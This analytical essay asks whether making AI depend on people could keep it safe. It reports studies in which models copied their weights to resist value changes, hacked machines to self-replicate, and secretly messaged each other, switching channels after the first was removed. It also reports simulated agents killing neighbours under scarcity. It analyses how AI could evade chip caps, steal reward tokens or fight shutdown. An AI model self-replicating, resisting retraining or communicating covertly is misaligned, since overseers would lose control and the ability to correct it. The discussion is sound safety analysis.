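In 2026 the American group Palisade Research tested whether AI models could break into computers and copy a model onto them, using machines it had deliberately made easy to hack. In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min (2026) reports success rates from 19% for one of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models to 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier Claude model, tested in May 2025, succeeded about 5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The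 Claude models had no access to their own weights, so Palisade asked them to install a Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

In one run, a Qwen model spread across four computers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The model needed only one high-end graphics processor. If every copy could make another each hour, one copy could become a million in less than a day. But this would take a million badly defended computers with the right processor, and the shortage of such computers would probably limit an AI's spread much more than time would.

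Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also describes 2025 research arguing that the ability to copy itself doesn't make a system dangerous on its own, and that its autonomy, objectives and access to tools and networks matter far more. This seems right, since ordinary computer worms have copied themselves for decades without trying to take over anything.

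There is less evidence about whether models want to copy themselves. The Trends Report found no sign that they attempt it spontaneously. However, the institute's announcement of RepliBench mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained models to act against their existing values. Some of the models tried to copy their weights elsewhere, apparently to preserve those values. The institute suggested that lack of ability might hold models back more than lack of motive. The two findings are compatible, because the researchers had set up a conflict that gave the models a reason to copy themselves. But companies often retrain their models, so a capable agent could easily face such a conflict.

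### Whether copies would share the original's goals

If an agent made 100,000 copies of itself, the copies might become its rivals. An agent that foresaw this might hesitate to copy itself, which would give people some of the protection that slow human reproduction gives them.

Exact copies start with the same values, but their interests can still conflict. Two copies that want a disease cured can work together, but if each wants to be the richest agent in the world, only one can succeed. Much therefore depends on whether an agent thinks of its copy as someone else. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or the same person running twice.

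Copies could also come to want different things as they did different work and received different instructions. An engineer can check in seconds that two files are identical, but this doesn't show that two copies still want the same things after a year in different jobs. Copies could limit these differences by regularly pooling what they had learned, as Hinton describes, or by going back to the original file. Frank's model of parasites predicts almost no conflict between identical parasites, although in cancer a few altered cells are enough to start a conflict.

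An agent may benefit from making a copy even if it doubts the copy's loyalty. Consider an agent with resources worth 100 that could raise the total to 180 by making a copy. If the copy stays loyal, the original controls all 180. If a disloyal copy would leave with half, the original would still have 90, so it should make the copy if the chance of loyalty is above about 11%. If a disloyal copy would take everything, the chance would have to be above about 56%. An agent could usually prevent a disloyal copy from taking everything by giving each copy only limited resources.

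Worries about loyalty probably wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself. Human rulers appoint generals who have ambitions of their own, because they can't run an army alone, and an exact copy seems less risky than a general.

An agent would have better reasons to hesitate before building a cleverer successor. It would have to make sure that the successor shared its goals, which is the same alignment problem people have with AI. The successor might also replace it. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" digital minds often, so that newer ones can use the hardware. The models in Anthropic's experiment tried to avoid having their values changed, and an agent with that preference might make many exact copies of itself but refuse to design a better version. This would slow AI's progress only if AI systems decided whether to build their successors, and at present companies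 decide that.

Some evidence suggests that agents cooperate readily. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that OpenAI agents in a security test secretly passed messages to one another, and found another way to do so after researchers removed the first. But the agents were trying to complete a test rather than divide power, so they may have had little reason to compete.

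A quarrel between copies wouldn't necessarily help people either. Copies that didn't need human workers would have little reason to compete for people's support the way rival lords once competed for peasants. A war between the copies could also kill many bystanders.

### Limiting the number of chips

People could try to limit AI's reproduction by controlling the supply of chips. If manufacturers supplied an AI with 100,000 chips a year and each lasted six years, it would never have more than 600,000. If each copy needed ten chips, it could run at most 60,000 copies. If the supply stopped, the number of running copies would fall as the chips wore out. This limit works for now, but only until AI can build chips without people.

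However, the number of copies could grow even if the number of chips did not. If engineers or the AI itself halved the chips needed per copy each year, the same 600,000 chips could run 1.9 million copies after five years. An agent also might not need its most capable version for every job. The model that spread across four countries in Palisade's test needed only one processor.

An AI might also get chips that nobody meant it to have. METR (2024) at first expected that AI agents operating outside human control would struggle to obtain money and hardware, but concluded that no decisive barriers would stop them from multiplying to the point where they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. For example, it estimated that a 5% share of one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

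METR may be right that nothing would stop such agents completely, but there are reasons to expect their operations to stay fairly small. A large operation uses more electricity and leaves more records than a small one, so investigators are more likely to find it. Agents with 1% of the world's chips would also face opponents with the other 99%, who could use their own AI systems to look for them. This advantage depends on those systems being on people's side.

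An AI can also multiply without escaping. When customers want more of a model, its developer runs more copies. A model with bad goals could get most of the copies it wanted by being useful and well behaved, and the developer would pay to run them. While that lasted, the AI would have an interest in pleasing its customers. A cap on the total number of chips would limit these copies as well as any that escaped.

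But companies make money by running more copies, and governments want at least as many chips as their rivals have. Each would prefer the others to accept a cap first, much as countries prefer others to cut emissions first. People can also evade controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and smugglers have since got many through.

A cap on chips would give people time to respond, as a long childhood does, but it might set the AI's interests against theirs. If an AI wanted more copies of itself, people would be keeping it from the chips it needed, whereas a person who wants more children needs other people in order to have them.

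## Proposals to make machines dependent on purpose

A digital agent has no body to protect and needs no partner, but people design it, or at least the circumstances it works in, so they might be able to give it a need that it lacks. Some researchers want to build machines that can be damaged and can detect the damage. Others would make machines want something that only people can supply, or bring them under laws that machines need as much as people do.

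### A body that can be damaged

Living things keep their internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the range that lets them survive. Biologists call this homeostasis. A person who gets too hot sweats, but also feels uncomfortable, and the discomfort makes them look for shade. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks feelings serve to prompt this kind of regulation, and that they are how a mind experiences the state of its body.

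Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, apply this idea to AI. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but Man and Damasio object that this definition doesn't specify whose goals. They think an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself. A machine with this goal would have to monitor its own condition, and a signal that some part needed repair would work rather like a feeling. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* reports that Man and Damasio see promise in soft robotics, which could supply the materials, and in deep learning.

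So far, this sounds like it would produce a machine like Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which resists being switched off. Man and Damasio respond by proposing to give the machine more feelings, so that it can understand what other beings' feelings are like for them and therefore empathize.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), who include Man and Damasio, go further. They argue that current methods teach AI to recognise and display emotions without feeling any, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour. They consider AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic necessary to protect people. USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, adds that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them, whereas AI has no pain or fear of death to restrain it.

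The argument seems to require three steps. The machine must have states that are bad for it, recognise similar states in others, and come to care about those states as it does about its own. A vulnerable body might supply the first step and help with the second, but it doesn't supply the third. Sociopaths have vulnerable bodies, and so did Stalin, who understood pain and still gave instructions for inflicting it on others.

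A vulnerable machine also wouldn't depend on people in particular. It would need electricity and spare parts, which another machine could provide. If the proposal worked, it would be because the machine cared about people, and the body would only be a way of teaching it to care.

### A test of a needy network

Man and Damasio tested a small part of their idea with Hartmut Neven of Google in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They trained a simple neural network to read handwritten digits that also changed its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and the digits 5 to 9 raised it.

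At regular intervals, such as every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the digit in front of it, which would change its learning rate, or reject it and keep its present rate. To decide, it simulated learning from the recent images at both rates and kept the one that made it more accurate.

The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. Without swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the network with needs. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every hundred images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network with needs kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate drifted at random, performed poorly and erratically.

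This shows that a network that can adjust its own learning rate copes better with a changing world, but it's less clear that vulnerability had much to do with the result. A programmer could let a network test two learning rates and choose the better one without making any digits help or harm it, but the experiment didn't include such a network. In the published pseudocode, the effect of a digit even depends on how the network classifies it. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, it gets the effect of a 7, so it isn't harmed by the mistake. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with the standard methods that adjust learning rates automatically.

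In any case, the experiment was about adaptation. The network couldn't die, and there was nobody else in its world to feel empathy for.

### What language models do when they might starve

An experiment with language models is more informative about how agents with a need treat one another. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents run by eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into a simulated world, a 30-by-30 grid. The design follows Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for sugar.

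Each agent had a store of energy. Staying still for a turn used 1 unit, moving used 2, and reproducing used 150. An agent that reached a patch of food gained 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive. When food was plentiful, the agents reproduced and shared energy without prompting.

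To test the effect of scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 turns, or longer if it killed its neighbour. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid and warned them that the way there led through poison that would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
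|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

These figures are all multiples of a sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. GPT-4o's 83% would then mean five attacks. One agent in the study apologised to its neighbour before attacking.

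Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models picked up a survival instinct from human writing, but the results in the table seem less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials, which would fit a survival instinct, but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away. Adding one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83% to 17%, so its behaviour depended heavily on how it interpreted the situation.

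All eight models had the same need, but three sometimes killed, two sometimes shared and three did neither. They differed in their training. The victims were other agents, so the experiment doesn't show how a starving AI would treat people, and all the models are more than a year old. Still, the results don't support the hope that vulnerability will make an agent gentle. If anything, needing scarce energy gave the agents a reason to attack that they wouldn't otherwise have had.

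Masumori and Ikegami draw a more hopeful lesson from the same results. They suggest that if AI agents have to survive, society can give resources and support to agents that respect its values and withhold them from the others. Such a plan would rely on making machines depend on the people who control those resources, rather than on empathy.

### A supply that people control

Bostrom discussed this kind of arrangement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calling it "incentive methods". These methods put an AI in a situation where doing what people want is its best way to get what it wants. Money, computing power and electricity could all serve as incentives, but an AI can get each from more than one source and might eventually produce them itself.

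Bostrom therefore also described an incentive that the AI couldn't produce itself. Its designers would make it value certain secret strings of numbers, called reward tokens, which they would generate before switching it on. They would hand over a few at a time for as long as it behaved well, and keep the rest where they could quickly destroy them.

This proposal is a clever reply to the weakest premise in the argument from dependence, that the agent has no substitute for what humans provide. A token made of 256 ones and zeros has about 10^77 possible values, too many for any computer to guess. An AI might learn to make its own chips, but greater intelligence wouldn't help it much in guessing a valid token.

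The AI could still steal the tokens, or trick or threaten the people guarding them. Suppose it expects to earn 300 tokens by serving people, who have 1,000 in store. If it tries to seize the store and fails, they destroy the tokens and it gets nothing.

| The AI's situation | Chance of success above which seizing the store pays |
|---|---|
| It values every token equally | 30% |
| Each extra token matters less to it (value is the square root of the number) | 55% |
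| The store holds only the 300 tokens it would earn | never |
| The store holds only 300, and it thinks people are 70% likely to pay | 70% |

Designers can therefore make theft less attractive by building an AI that is easily satisfied and by keeping no more tokens than they intend to give it. But the last row shows that they also have to be trustworthy, because an AI that suspects its owners plan to replace it with a newer model has good reason to steal the tokens rather than wait to receive them.

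In the first two rows and the last one, people's safety also depends on the AI's chance of success staying low. That chance presumably rises as the AI gets more capable, so tokens would work worst with the agents people have most reason to worry about. Chips have the same weakness, since capping an AI's supply restrains it only until it can take or make its own. Biologists kept phages dependent on their hosts by physically blocking every other way to spread, but the phages weren't trying to get around the barriers.

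Tokens also wouldn't protect many people. The AI would need only whoever held the tokens, and it would have no reason to care about anyone else unless the holders made that a condition of handing them over. A dictator or a criminal who got the tokens would have a very capable AI working for them. And once the AI had all the tokens it could ever get, it would no longer have a reason to behave.

Making an AI want the tokens at all is also difficult, because developers don't write goals into present-day AI systems directly. They reward some behaviour during training and hope that the system ends up wanting what they intended. An AI trained to earn tokens might instead want praise, high scores, or something nobody has thought of. If developers could give an AI exactly the goal they chose, they could try to make it care about people instead. Bostrom's scheme would simplify the problem of setting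 an AI's values, because "collect these numbers" is much easier to define than human welfare, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

### Laws that machines would need too

Machines might depend on something that no one person can grant or withhold, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks the law could serve this purpose. When he asked students in a class what sort of robots they wanted in future, most said weak, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson (2009) argues in *Prefer Law to Values* that this is a mistake. Someone choosing a country to retire to would want a prosperous place where they were unlikely to be robbed, rather than one whose people were stupid and sickly.

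Hanson expects people to end up in much the same position as those pensioners, with few skills to offer vastly more capable machines. People would then depend on the machines respecting their property. If the machines kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, he thinks people could live comfortably on their savings for a very long time, whatever the machines valued.

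The argument depends mostly on the "if", and *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post that began as a doubtful response to Hanson, tries to support it. The post treats law as an agreement by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Under such an agreement, strong agents leave weak ones alone because an even stronger alliance would punish them for attacking.

Two things keep this arrangement stable even without kindness. First, anyone who wants to break the agreement has to recruit a majority before the existing majority finds out, and each person they approach might report them. Second, a group that robs one minority shows that it can be done, so its members then have to worry about who will be next.

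A simple example shows how strongly this second worry could deter robbery. If ten equally powerful AIs owned 95% of the world's wealth, or 9.5% each, and robbed people of the remaining 5% and split it equally, each would own 10%. That gain is so small that an AI should refuse to join in if it thinks the robbery would create even a 5% chance of losing everything it owns in a later one. If people owned half the wealth, each AI would double its holdings by robbing them, and the chance would have to be 50% to deter it. People would therefore be safer, at least from this motive, if machines were already very rich.

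The post takes seriously the objection that machines could agree on a rule that excluded only people. A robbery frightens onlookers only if they think they could be robbed too, and few boundaries are clearer than the one between humans and machines. If every AI expects only humans to be robbed, the 5% chance might fall almost to zero.

Human law has drawn lines like this before. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native American nations had a right to occupy their land but couldn't sell it to private buyers. Settlers relied on property law among themselves throughout the century in which they took most of the continent. Native Americans' loss of title didn't make the settlers' titles less secure. In some ways the ruling made the settlers' titles more secure, because it confirmed that good title came from the government.

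The LessWrong post suggests blurring the line between people and machines. A wide variety of machines and human-machine mixtures, along with friendships and business dealings between them, would make it harder to say where the law should stop applying. The post considers separate laws for people and machines from the start the worst arrangement. This advice is sensible, but the machines would have to be varied as well as numerous. If the ten AIs were copies of one model with the same goals, they would barely need to recruit one another. The post also concedes that an agent more powerful than everyone else combined needn't worry about the law at all.

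Even if machines obeyed the law perfectly, people might end up badly off, because the law would protect only their property. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post on Hanson's blog, notes that rich neighbours can outbid poorer ones for things in limited supply, such as houses with a view of the sea. It concludes that people should prefer neighbours who want different things from them. An AI that wanted land and energy would be a bad neighbour in this respect, because people want both too.

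*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another reply to Hanson, questions whether law is the right goal. Trading with the world economy makes people much richer, but they would do far better if the whole world economy were devoted above all to pleasing them. Hanson could still answer that good law is easier to get, but the comparison shows how much people would give up by settling for it.

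### Giving machines something to lose

Hanson relies on machines needing law to deal with one another, whereas Salib and Goldstein, scholars of law and philosophy, would make them need it to deal with people. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begins with a game between humans and a fairly capable AI whose goals differ from theirs. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it by trying to disable it permanently. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack, since either would stop it pursuing its goals. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

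| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans are going to attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If they aren't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so each side gets 1,000 when each could have had 3,000 by ignoring the other. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein think that order is realistic because an AI company has a strong reason to replace a model that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the model has a strong reason to resist.

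Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't change this, because it already expects people to shut it down. Promising not to delete it might seem more useful. Salib and Goldstein model this promise as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to the AI in the bottom-left cell, where humans now make the AI work for them instead of destroying it. That leaves 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI would rather obey and get 1,500 than fight and get 1,000, and humans would rather have its labour than leave it alone.

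This peace lasts only while people exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would do better by attacking them. The peace is also fragile. If the 5,000 in the original game were 3,999, no promise of this kind could work, because the AI needs at least 1,000 to obey and humans need at least 3,000 to prefer its labour to leaving it alone, for a total of 4,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A single contract to keep the peace could not be enforced, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the complaint. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts because they are small. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for some computing power, then make further deals. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end all future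 deals.

If trade gives each side 100 a year for as long as both keep the peace, a patient AI would rather trade than attack. Attacking a peaceful opponent still yields 5,000, while peace yields 3,000 at first and reaches 5,000 after 20 years of trade. Mutual attack is still possible, though, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Each side therefore has to believe that the other wants peace.

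The result also depends on what the AI could do with what it seized. If it could use people's land and computers to earn an extra 100 a year by itself, the gains from trade would never catch up with the gains from attack. People would again need to offer something that the AI couldn't produce as cheaply with their resources. Salib and Goldstein expect people to be able to do this for longer than most commentators think, partly because of comparative advantage. But even where comparative advantage holds, an agent could take the land instead of paying for the labour.

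The argument covers only moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of winning a fight with humanity but would run a serious risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein also discuss the danger that AIs would use their earnings to become more powerful, and consider it smaller than it looks. But an AI could spend those earnings on robots and chip factories, much as Uber spent money from its drivers' fares on trying to replace the drivers. Every such purchase would bring the AI closer to no longer needing to trade.

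One advantage of letting AIs own property, rather than relying on reward tokens, is that nobody has to choose the AIs' goals. Most agents can use money, whatever their goals are. An agent with property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence, but they can do very little to an agent that owns nothing and expects to be deleted.

Companies would probably be the first to object, because they now own their AI systems outright and keep everything the systems earn. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses whether a company could profit from AIs with such rights. A company would have much less reason to spend billions building an AI that could keep its earnings and refuse work, unless the law also gave the company a share of those earnings.

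### Infants and mothers

On the whole, babies have always lived safely among people far more capable than they are. They can't work, fight, sign contracts or go on strike, and they own nothing that an adult couldn't take. Most still survive, because an adult feeds them several times a night for months.

The argument from dependence requires the stronger party to need the weaker one, but here the weaker party needs the stronger, which could manage perfectly well alone. A baby is safe because its parents love it. Parents have sometimes relied on grown children to support them in old age, but they also look after babies who will never be able to repay them.

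In 2025 Hinton took this as a model for AI and proposed giving machines something like maternal instincts. He said that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. But "controls" is too strong, because a baby cannot force its mother to come. Its cry can get her out of bed only because she already cares about the baby, and the same cry has much less effect on a stranger in the next flat.

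Hinton's proposal therefore depends on the machine's values rather than its needs, which makes it more durable than the others in one respect. A mother doesn't feed her baby to get something in return, so she doesn't stop when she can get that thing more easily elsewhere. An AI with similar feelings toward humans could become self-sufficient without giving them reason to worry.

But engineers would have to give it those feelings, and Hinton admitted that he didn't know how they would do this. Maternal care evolved over a very long time, and selection favoured it because a mother's genes survive in her children. An AI's weights don't survive in the people it looks after, so if selection acted on AI systems at all, it wouldn't favour care for people in the same way. Maternal care is also less dependable than the comparison suggests. Some mothers neglect their babies, and many who love their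 own are indifferent to other people's, so an AI with a mother's instincts might care only about its owner.

Even a devoted mother decides what her baby eats, where it sleeps and whom it meets. Few people object, because babies can't make these decisions and will outgrow the need for someone else to make them. People in the care of a much more capable AI wouldn't outgrow that care, and their freedom would depend on how much the AI thought was good for them.
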